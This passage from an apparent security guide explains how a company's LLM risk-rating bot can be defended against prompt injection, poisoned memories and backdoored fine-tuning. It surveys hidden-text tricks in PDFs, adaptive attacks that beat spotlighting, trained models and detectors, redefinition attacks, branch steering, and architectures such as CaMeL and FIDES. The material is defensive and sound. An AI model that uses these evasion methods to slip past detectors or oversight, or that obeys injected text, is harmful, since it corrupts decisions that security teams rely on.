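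Each entry also needs a provenance record, stored separately from its text, that shows who wrote it, where and when. A precedent's record should also show who approved it, and a memory's record should list the documents the tool was reading when it wrote the memory. Dash and colleagues recommend such records so that a tool can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or exclude them. A summary that mixes a policy with a Slack thread should count as untrusted, because nobody can tell which parts came from which source. Provenance doesn't show that an entry is true, and an intruder using a reviewer's account would leave a record that looks legitimate.

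The bot should then wait, perhaps for two weeks, before using new entries, and it should notify the owner of the page or dataset of the change in the meantime. The delay stops a project owner from editing a policy on Thursday to launch on Friday. It does nothing against a patient attacker unless somebody reads the notice. Changes that make a policy stricter can take effect at once, since a mistake would mainly cause some unnecessary reviews.

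### Finding and undoing the damage

Some false entries will get through, so Dunmore needs a test set of past projects with scores that several reviewers have agreed on, stored where neither the bot nor project teams can change it. The team runs the bot on these projects before and after every update to a store and compares the results for each kind of project, because an overall average would hide a large change in a rare kind. If exports of employee data are 2% of projects and their scores fall by 30 points, the average falls by only 0.6 points. The test set should also contain extra examples of the riskiest kinds, since one or two projects are too few to distinguish an attack from the model's usual variation. The test set will not reveal a backdoor unless one of its documents happens to contain the trigger.

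The same set can show whether a defence is worth keeping. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found that defences against poisoned knowledge bases can stop some attacks but cause the system to give the attacker's answer in other cases. They recommend asking the system the same questions under four conditions: poisoned and clean knowledge bases, each with and without the defence. Counting only blocked attacks would miss the errors the defence causes.

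Finally, Dunmore should keep dated versions of every store and log which entries the bot read for each decision, and in which version. Suppose someone altered the data-sharing policy on March 1 and the security team noticed on April 30. The team would restore the version from before March 1, add back the legitimate changes made since, and search the log for decisions that used the altered page. If the bot had waived review for 60 projects in those two months but read the page for only nine of them, reviewing the nine would cost $18,000 at $2,000 each. Without the log, the team would have to review all 60 for $120,000.

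The team also has to check later decisions, because any of those nine projects may have produced a memory or a precedent that influenced them, as the copies in A-MEM did. If nobody knows which entry caused a wrong score, software may help to find it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) mentions but does not test two research systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, that trace wrong answers back to poisoned texts.

Fine-tuning is harder to undo because nobody can delete a single example from a trained model. Dunmore would have to return to an earlier model and train it again without the false examples. Tong and colleagues tested an easier repair on small open models. Averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models lowered the inflated score from 4.9 to 1.6, even though both models contained a backdoor. Customers of commercial models usually can't edit the parameters this way. A company that expects to correct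 its past decisions often is better off keeping them in a searchable store, where it can remove one false entry in minutes.

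## Cleaning, labelling and screening text before the model reads it

Dunmore's code handles every document and message before the model does, so it can remove text that people can't see, mark the rest as untrusted, and hold back anything that looks like an attack. Dunmore can also choose a model trained to resist injected instructions. Most of these measures need few resources and stop ordinary attacks, but several have failed almost completely against text designed to get past them.

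### Text that only software reads

A design document can contain a paragraph that is meant for the model and hidden from human readers. *PhantomLint* (2025) proposes a way to detect such text and describes the main ways of hiding it. The most common is to give the text the same colour as its background. A PDF can also draw letters with no outline or fill, so they are invisible on the page but a program can still copy them. Other methods are to cover the text with an image or place it outside the displayed area.

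*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) reviews further ways to hide text from readers. A comment in a web page's code is in the source text but doesn't appear in the browser. An altered font can display one letter while the file records another, and some Unicode characters have no visible shape. Ordinary files also contain text that readers rarely look at, such as margin comments and metadata (the title, author and keyword fields stored with the file).

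Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested whether models follow instructions that people can't see. They gave six models PDFs containing sums as easy as 1 + 2, so that a wrong answer was unlikely to be the model's own mistake. Some files also contained an instruction, in black or white type, to skip the question and give a particular answer. GPT-4o answered a true-or-false question correctly without the instruction and wrongly with it, whether the type was black or white. The researchers then showed all six models screenshots of two of the files, and none could read the white text. Two files are a small sample, but the result is to be expected because white text on a white page isn't visible in a screenshot.

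### Comparing the file with the page

Most tools extract a PDF's text as one plain string, which discards the colour, size and position of the letters. A filter that runs after this step cannot tell that a sentence was invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian measured the effect of this using 29,322 computer-generated PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. Meta's PromptGuard filter, given only the extracted text, found about 25% of the attacked files in the test set. A detector that also used the file's structure missed 2 of 973 attacked files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones.

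Half of those clean files were harmless variants that the researchers matched to the attacked files. The detector was 95.9% accurate on the matched pairs, which implies that nearly all of its false alarms came from this half, where it flagged about 8% of the files. It also did poorly on some hiding methods missing from its training data. When the first letters of successive lines or words spelled out the message, it ranked the attacked file above its harmless match only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

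A third detector, which used only the text, scored perfectly. The researchers discounted this score because the detector relied partly on artificial phrases that their own software had left in the files. A vendor's perfect score on a test that the vendor generated may have a similar explanation.

*PhantomLint* argues that detecting hidden text should not depend on how it was hidden. Dunmore can follow this advice by comparing what the file contains with what the page shows. Its code draws each page as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and looks for passages in the text extracted from the file that are missing from the image. It sends those passages to a reviewer instead of the model. The same check applies whether the author used white type, a covering image or a trick that nobody has described yet.

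Comparing the extracted text with the page image is safer than flagging all invisible text. Scanners often add an invisible text layer to a PDF to make it searchable. That layer matches the image, so a legitimate scan passes. The comparison also lets Dunmore keep the extracted wording wherever the two match. Using OCR alone would be simpler, but OCR misreads small print and tables, and a wrong digit could change the number of salaries a project appears to expose.

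Slack messages have no pages to compare, so Dunmore's code can instead delete invisible characters, with exceptions for emoji and for languages such as Persian, which use some of them legitimately. It can also leave out all metadata. If the project bot needs margin comments, the code should pass them on as separate items with their authors' names.

These steps take some processing time, and OCR errors cause a few false alarms. They don't stop text that is technically visible, such as small, pale print on page 40 or an instruction written inside a diagram. A project owner at Dunmore may not need to hide the instruction at all. If the bot waives the review, no security engineer reads the document, so only the owner's colleagues might notice an instruction in ordinary black type.

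### Marking untrusted text

The code can then show the model which text is untrusted. If it puts delimiters around the text, it should generate new random ones for each request, because an author who knows a fixed delimiter can copy it and make the document appear to end early. A provenance label adds the author's user ID, the source and the date, all taken from the platform's records. The label can show the model that a comment claiming the security team's approval came from an engineer on the payroll project.

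Microsoft's "spotlighting" marks untrusted text in ways that are harder for the model to lose track of. One version inserts a special character between the words throughout the text. Another encodes the text so that it looks nothing like an instruction, but this also makes it harder for weaker models to read. In both versions, the prompt instructs the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

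Such methods score very well on standard tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent comes across injected instructions. One was a form of spotlighting that uses delimiters, and the other was "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

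The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, then tried an **adaptive attack**, which is revised in response to the defence it faces. Their software asked an LLM for variations on an attack, scored the results and started the next round from the best variations. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The researchers also held a contest in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

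One successful attack presented the harmful step as something the assistant had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help here, because the model treats the harmful step as part of that request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

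Labels add only a few words to each prompt, so Dunmore should use them. Pandey and Bhujang measured a large benefit from labels, but it might not hold against an engineer who can revise and resubmit a document.

### Models trained to rank instructions

A developer can also train the model to put the operator's instructions above anything it reads in a document, an approach called the **instruction hierarchy**. The training examples include documents with conflicting instructions, and the developer rewards answers that ignore those instructions. StruQ, a research method, trains a model to take instructions from one part of its input and data from another. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that follows the operator over the one that follows the injected text.

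Meta SecAlign, a later model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks and 96% on the adaptive attack of Nasr and colleagues. Their attack on StruQ worked in every case they tried. Most of the successful texts imitated messages from the operator, which exploits the same weakness as forged authority. The researchers compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. In that work, only training that kept searching for new attacks as the model learned gave meaningful protection.

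Commercial models have improved since then, but the published figures are hard to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results from October 2026, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, a failure rate of about 1 in 35. Design documents and Slack threads reach Dunmore's model indirectly, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

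*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that GPT-6 Astra failed 8.5% of indirect tests and Claude Opus 5 failed 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also gives 4.8% for Opus 5, but as the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If both numbers come from the same test, Astra's 8.5% also describes repeated attempts and can't be compared with Sol's 1 in 35.

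Anthropic's figure comes from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked on several models. Fable 5.1 had the best result, with attacks succeeding 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

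Anthropic also reports results for two attackers from Gray Swan that had practised on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Each had 200 attempts per scenario. The models in the table used extended thinking (reasoning before answering) and had no injection detector.

| Model | Benchmark: at least one success in 15 attempts | First trained attacker: share of attempts | Stronger trained attacker: share of attempts |
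|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 ranks best against the first attacker and worst against the stronger one, so a benchmark of known attacks is a poor guide to how a model will do against someone who has practised on the same task.

The results also depend on which model answers. In the first coding test, Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the second, it sent about 64%. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in these two tests came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the first test or the 2,826 in the second. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to Opus 4.8, because the filter determined which requests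 each model received.

The same could happen to a security tool, since alerts and design reviews are full of talk about vulnerabilities. Dunmore should record which model produced each score and test the fallback model as well as the one it pays for. It also has to repeat these tests after an upgrade. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its successor only ten weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

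Progress against prompt injection has been fast in some settings. VentureBeat reports on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a similar test in September, 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different one of the 14 scenarios.

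Most of these tests count harmful actions, such as sending private data to a stranger, but a risk rater can fail without taking any action, by lowering a score from 52 to 49. A model that resists injected commands may also still believe false claims. In Anthropic's separate behaviour audit, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An example of such a claim at Dunmore is a note saying that the security team has already approved the payroll export.

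### Detectors

A detector estimates whether text contains an attack before the main model reads it or acts on it. Most detectors are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. A company can also use a large model as the detector. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so screening 10,000 messages a day at 500 tokens each would cost $40 a day, plus the cost of the model's output.

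Nasr and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on four small detectors. It beat Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. The attacking software had access to each detector's confidence score, which an engineer at Dunmore normally couldn't see. But people in the contest also got past every detector, some of them with little feedback. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

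Other detectors rely on a secret, such as DataSentinel's hidden test instruction, which should reveal any text that takes control of the model. The researchers wrote text that passed this check and still made a model meant to judge whether writing was positive or negative sort spam instead, with over 80% accuracy. The text redefined the model's job rather than ordering the model to drop it, and the output looked normal. A design document could do something similar with a glossary that defines "high risk" so narrowly that it excludes the payroll export.

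MELON, another such detector, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the text it read rather than from the user. The adaptive attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. MELON would be little use for Dunmore's project bot, because the bot only returns a score and takes no actions to compare.

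The best evidence for detectors comes from Anthropic, which cites *The Attacker Moves Second* and now publishes results against adaptive attackers. Its "probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%, so the same detector can help one model far more than another.

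The probes helped less when the attacker could keep trying. Within 200 attempts, the stronger attacker broke Fable 5.1 in 38 of 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them. The first attacker succeeded in 31 without probes and in 18 with them. A detector of this kind mainly makes an attacker try more often, so it helps Dunmore only if Dunmore limits resubmissions and someone notices when an engineer keeps uploading the same document.

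### Whether a filter has to detect lies

OpenAI objects to filters because catching a developed attack means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The restructuring email claimed that the assistant had permission to process employee records. That would be true at some companies, and the email alone doesn't give a filter enough information to distinguish them from the others.

Nasr and colleagues partly agree. Many of their successful attack texts showed no clear intent to override anything, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless messages. But the researchers still call detectors useful, because some real attackers are careless and opportunistic and won't run an optimisation program.

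Anthropic's answer is that its adaptive tests are deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. In some products Anthropic also pairs its probes with a second filter that checks the model's actions, so an attack has to get past both. With this combination, none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 in a web browser succeeded, compared with 29 without it. However, Anthropic's red team had developed those attacks against an older model, so this result may not hold against attacks designed for the combination.

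A filter can also sometimes flag text without checking whether its claims are true. Statements about what an AI assistant may do are unusual in an email about restructuring, and a filter could flag them for that reason alone. It would also flag some harmless documents, such as a design for a new chatbot that quotes the chatbot's instructions, or a thread in which the security team discusses a recent attack.

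OpenAI's argument still applies fully to false evidence, such as the claim about anonymous totals, which isn't addressed to an assistant. Anthropic's point about unfamiliar targets is also weaker at Dunmore, because the most likely attacker there is an employee who has watched the bot score other projects.

### One attack in 10,000 messages

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade can swamp a security team with false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that Dunmore's bots read 10,000 messages a day and that one is malicious. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On an average day it raises

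9,999 × 1% ≈ 100 false alarms and 1 × 95% = 0.95 true ones.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the alarms take more than eight hours a day, and the analyst will soon learn to dismiss them without reading. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the detector classifies about 99% of messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

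The table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate and the kind of text. It assumes the detector always catches 95% of attacks, although a stricter threshold would normally make it miss more of them. The last row assumes that 3 in 1,000 design documents contain an attack.

| Text screened | False alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
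| 10,000 messages, 1 malicious | 1% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 messages, 1 malicious | 0.1% | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 10,000 messages, 1 malicious | 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 1,000 design documents, 3 malicious | 1% | 10 | 2.85 | 22% |

Dunmore can reduce alarms by screening only the text that a bot is about to use in a decision. If the bots use 200 of the day's 10,000 messages to grant access or score a project, a detector that runs when a bot retrieves a message raises about two false alarms a day instead of 100. It still checks the old message in a forgotten channel when a bot retrieves it.

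A detector is more useful on design documents than on chat, because there are fewer documents and each mistake costs more. Suppose the project bot would otherwise waive review for 1,000 documents, three of which contain injected text and hide a serious flaw. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector sends about ten honest projects to a reviewer unnecessarily, which costs $20,000. Each flaw it exposes saves $398,000, the $400,000 loss minus the $2,000 review. The detector therefore pays for itself if it catches more than about 2% of the attacks, so even one that misses over 90% can be worth having.

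That result depends on what the attackers are hiding. If only one in ten manipulated projects has a serious flaw, the detector has to catch about 18% of the attacks to break even, so a detector that adaptive attacks beat 90% of the time would lose money. The calculation also leaves out projects that rely on false claims.

When the tool flags text, it should suspend any automatic decision and send the text to a person rather than discard it. If the triage bot dropped every alert that contained suspicious text, an intruder could hide a break-in by adding an obvious injection to the log.

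## Computing the score so that untrusted text has limited influence

Filters, labels and better-trained models make it less likely that a design document misleads the project bot, but some documents still will. Dunmore can limit the harm by changing how the bot computes the score. The model now returns the score directly, so text that sways the model can move the score anywhere between 0 and 100.

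### Splitting the reading from the scoring

In a split design, one model reads the document and fills in a form. The model has no tools, and each field accepts only a number, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. For the payroll export, the form might have fields for what kinds of data the project reads, how many people the data describes and whether any of it leaves Dunmore. Ordinary code then converts the answers to points and adds them up.

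The form has no field for a score, so the model can no longer obey an injected order to return a score of 5. The form also can't carry an instruction to another model or a link into a Slack reply. Its questions are narrower than "How risky is this project?" That should help, because attacks on LLM judges have changed fewer verdicts on facts than on summaries.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on this principle. In the shopping agent, an isolated model read each customer review and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The agent that chose what to buy received only the median of each rating and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the isolated model turned emails into a list of time slots, and in the bug-fixing agent, it turned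 a bug report into categories, file numbers and line numbers.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, split design | Attack success, ordinary design | Attack success, split design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a number can't contain a command. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes because the wording of a bug report often contains the clue to the bug. A design document is more like a bug report than a list of meeting times, because the detail a reviewer most needs may be an unusual one that the form has no field for. In Choi's test on malicious programs, direct verdicts were more accurate than fixed rules, which also suggests that a fixed structure can miss important details.

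Dunmore can recover some of the information the form loses. The form can include a yes-or-no field for whether the document describes a risk that the other questions don't cover, and a yes would add points. Each answer can also include a paragraph number, much like the line numbers the bug-fixing agent returned, so that a reviewer can read the original passage instead of a model's summary.

The form can still contain false answers. Jacob and colleagues leave misleading information out of their definition of an attack and say that their method doesn't prevent deception. If the engineer wrongly writes that the export contains anonymous totals, the reading model will probably enter "no personal data". An injected command could have the same effect by telling the model to answer no to everything. Pandey and Bhujang found that limiting the model to fixed answers doesn't reliably help it resist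 such commands.

The bot should also read each project's documents in a separate call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar tool, which ranks job applicants. If one prompt contains every résumé, an applicant can hide an instruction to reject anyone who worked at a certain company. If an isolated model scores each résumé and code ranks the scores, applicants can no longer harm their rivals this way. They can still raise their own rank, as they could by lying on their résumé. Likewise, separate calls would not stop a project owner who wants a waiver from manipulating their own project's score.

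### The minimum score

To limit the effect of lies, the code needs facts that the document can't change. A **minimum score** is a lower limit on the risk score, computed from trusted records, that untrusted text cannot reduce. The code applies it last:

final score = the larger of the model's score and the minimum score.

OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation and building the same ones. Few companies would let a new employee waive the review of a customer database because the project's own team had written a reassuring document.

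Suppose Dunmore wants to change a web service where customers download invoices. Dunmore's rules give 30 points to a service that faces the internet, 30 to one that holds customer data and 20 to one that sends data to a vendor. All three apply, so the service should score 80. The inventory records the internet connection and the customer data, but only the design document mentions the vendor. The document also says, falsely, that only employees can reach the service and that it holds test data.

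| Design | Calculation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns the score | The model believes the document | 20 | Waived |
| Fixed fields | 0 for internet, 0 for customer data, 20 for the vendor | 20 | Waived |
| Minimum score | The larger of 20 and 60 | 60 | Reviewed |
| Text can only raise the score | 60 from the inventory, plus 20 for the vendor | 80 | Reviewed |

Fixed fields would make the mistake easier for a reviewer to find, because they show two wrong answers instead of one unexplained number, but no reviewer looks at them. With a minimum score, the project goes to a reviewer even though the lie still misleads the model.

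The last row shows a stricter rule, under which untrusted text may raise a score but never lower it. The code starts with the points from trusted records and adds points for any further risk the text reveals.

This rule matters most when the records show only part of the risk. Early in the payroll project, the only trusted fact may be that the team has requested access to the payroll database, which is worth 30 points. With a minimum of 30, an injected comment could lower the score from 68 to 30, low enough for the review to be waived. Under the stricter rule, the design document's own statement that data goes to a vendor adds 20 points, for a total of 50. That is enough to require a review, and no later comment or Slack message can remove those points. The owner could still leave the vendor out, so the code has to treat an unanswered question as a risk, as the claim-checking procedure does.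 A simpler option for Dunmore is to set the minimum at 50 for payroll data.

Neither rule works if the document determines which record the code looks up. If the model takes the service's name from the document, an engineer can name a harmless service and receive that service's minimum score. The code should instead take the service's identity from the system that will release it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) identifies the same weakness in a group of research systems that depend on knowing where data came from. It argues that deployments will fail at establishing this, and that none of the surveyed systems specifies well enough how to do it. In one system, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. Dunmore should not treat missing information as safe, and should give a service with no inventory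 entry a score of at least 50.

### What the limits cost

Suppose the bot now waives 200 projects a year and the minimum score would send 30 of them to a reviewer, at a cost of $60,000. If those 30 projects have the ordinary miss rate of 0.2%, the reviews prevent an expected $24,000 of losses, for a net cost of $36,000. The minimum score pays for itself if it also exposes one deliberately hidden serious flaw, which would cause a $400,000 loss, about every 11 years. It probably does better than that, because services that face the internet and hold customer data are likely to have more flaws than average.

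The stricter rule is more expensive because it ignores true reassurances that no record confirms. If it sent 80 of the 200 projects to review, the net cost would be $96,000 a year, and it would have to expose a hidden flaw about every four years to cover that cost. Dunmore might use the minimum score for all projects and the stricter rule only for those that touch payroll or customer data.

Both rules depend on accurate records. If a team emptied a service's database of customer data last year but the inventory still lists that data, every change to the service goes to review unnecessarily. If the inventory omits customer data that the service does hold, the minimum score is too low and the document's text can again determine the outcome. Someone outside the project's team should approve any correction that lowers a minimum score.

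Anyone who can raise scores can also flood the reviewers with false alarms. An employee could post alarming messages about other teams' projects in public channels, where the bot would retrieve them. If the reviewers handle ten projects a week, 40 false alarms would occupy them for four weeks and cost $80,000. The attacker's own project would then go to a hurried reviewer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

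Dunmore can sort the review queue by minimum score, which the attacker can't change, so that false alarms about harmless projects stay at the bottom. It can also limit how many points text from outside a project's team may add. A genuine warning from another team could then count for too little, so the bot should also show such messages to a security engineer.

### The dual-model pattern and its relatives

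These designs adapt research on AI agents, which mostly aims to stop an injected instruction from sending an email or deleting a file. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to delete all of its owner's emails, and proposes dividing the assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

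Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, describe six such patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Sending a request to the right queue |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Looking up the same records for every project |
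| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Filling in one form for each source |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through variables | Copying a project description into a ticket |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, which can call tools and quarantined models | Investigations with many steps |
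| Context minimisation | The system deletes text that later steps don't need | Removing a request before drafting the reply |

All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba. Under Biba's rules, a program that reads untrusted data drops to the data's level of trust and can no longer authorise anything above that level.

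Dunmore's bot breaks this principle every time it waives a review, because a waiver is an action with consequences and the bot has just read the owner's document. Following the principle fully would rule out automatic waivers based on a document. The minimum score is a compromise that allows such waivers only when trusted records suggest that little is at stake.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant reads its user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply, and sends the reply to the stranger. An instruction in the email can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, so the assistant leaks them even though it takes exactly the steps it planned.

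Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is meant to close this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system fetches any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. In the notes example, the tag would show that the reply depends on private text, and a policy could block the email.

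According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks where information came from. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result counts as untrusted if any piece was, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result. Ordinary code checks these labels before any important action.

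With labels alone, one untrusted email would taint everything after it in the conversation and soon leave the agent unable to act. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can query through a quarantined model. For example, a user might want an event created if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planning model can request a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of information. If the answer is yes, another quarantined call extracts the details and passes them directly to the calendar.

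Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo but left out the restricted answers, which few AgentDojo tasks needed. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
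|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Security restrictions lowered FIDES's task completion rate by an average of about 34 percentage points across the four settings, compared with the unprotected agent. Many of the banking tasks it could no longer complete required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

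### Later tests and successors

CaMeL and FIDES look best on tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which include all but 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan based on what it finds, for example when a website sends a login code by email. With each of the four main models, no attack succeeded against CaMeL on these tasks, but CaMeL completed none of them. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53%. Two more flexible systems, DRIFT and Progent, completed 30% and 7%.

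This is less of a problem for Dunmore's project bot, which takes the same steps for every project: it reads the document, looks up the records, and computes the score. Investigating alerts is closer to the *AgentDyn* tasks, because each finding determines where the agent should look next.

Splitting a tool into several agents creates another weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The researchers asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, after planting an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

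The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5's rate was zero even without a defence, so the fixed attacks in this test were too weak to reveal much about the newest models.

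On a separate set of professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average and by less than 1 point for those two. Dunmore would face the same weakness if its reading model wrote a free-text summary for a second model to score, but using fixed fields avoids it.

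Most of these results come from fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A model writes the rules, so the researchers disguised the harmful action as a routine step to get it added to the permitted list. With a small open model as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of an ordinary attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. But the researchers tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, and its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also lowered task completion under the ordinary attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

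### A secure process can still return the wrong score

None of these systems guarantees a correct judgement about untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that aims to verify CaMeL's plans before they run, explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can't instruct the privileged one and can only alter the value stored in a variable. That is a large improvement for an email assistant, but in a risk rater that value is the score, so an injection can still change it.

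Costa and colleagues acknowledge that text in an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Some of the attacks they excluded from their count changed only the text of an answer, without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. CaMeL's developers also exclude such attacks, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Excluding them is sensible in research on agents' actions, but a vendor's claim of "zero successful injections" may therefore leave out the failure Dunmore cares about most.

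Restricting the answer to one bit doesn't solve this, because whether to grant a waiver is a one-bit decision. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it "branch steering" when untrusted data selects one of the paths that a trusted program already contains. Dunmore's code can either open a review ticket or post a waiver, and an engineer who lies about the payroll data can steer it to the waiver.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a similar case about secrets, in which a program sends a stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Which number it sends can reveal private information, even though neither number is private. At Dunmore, the words "review waived" likewise come from trusted code, so a tag on the words would show nothing wrong. The code has to record that the choice of those words depended on an untrusted document.

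Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in this field is handling tasks in which an important action must depend on untrusted content. Existing systems usually ask a person to approve the action. Requiring approval for every project would defeat the purpose of a project bot, so Dunmore has to decide which projects are safe enough to leave to the bot. CaMeL and FIDES could still protect the bot's other outputs, for example by keeping payroll details from an earlier review out of its replies in a shared channel.

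### Second models, votes and critics

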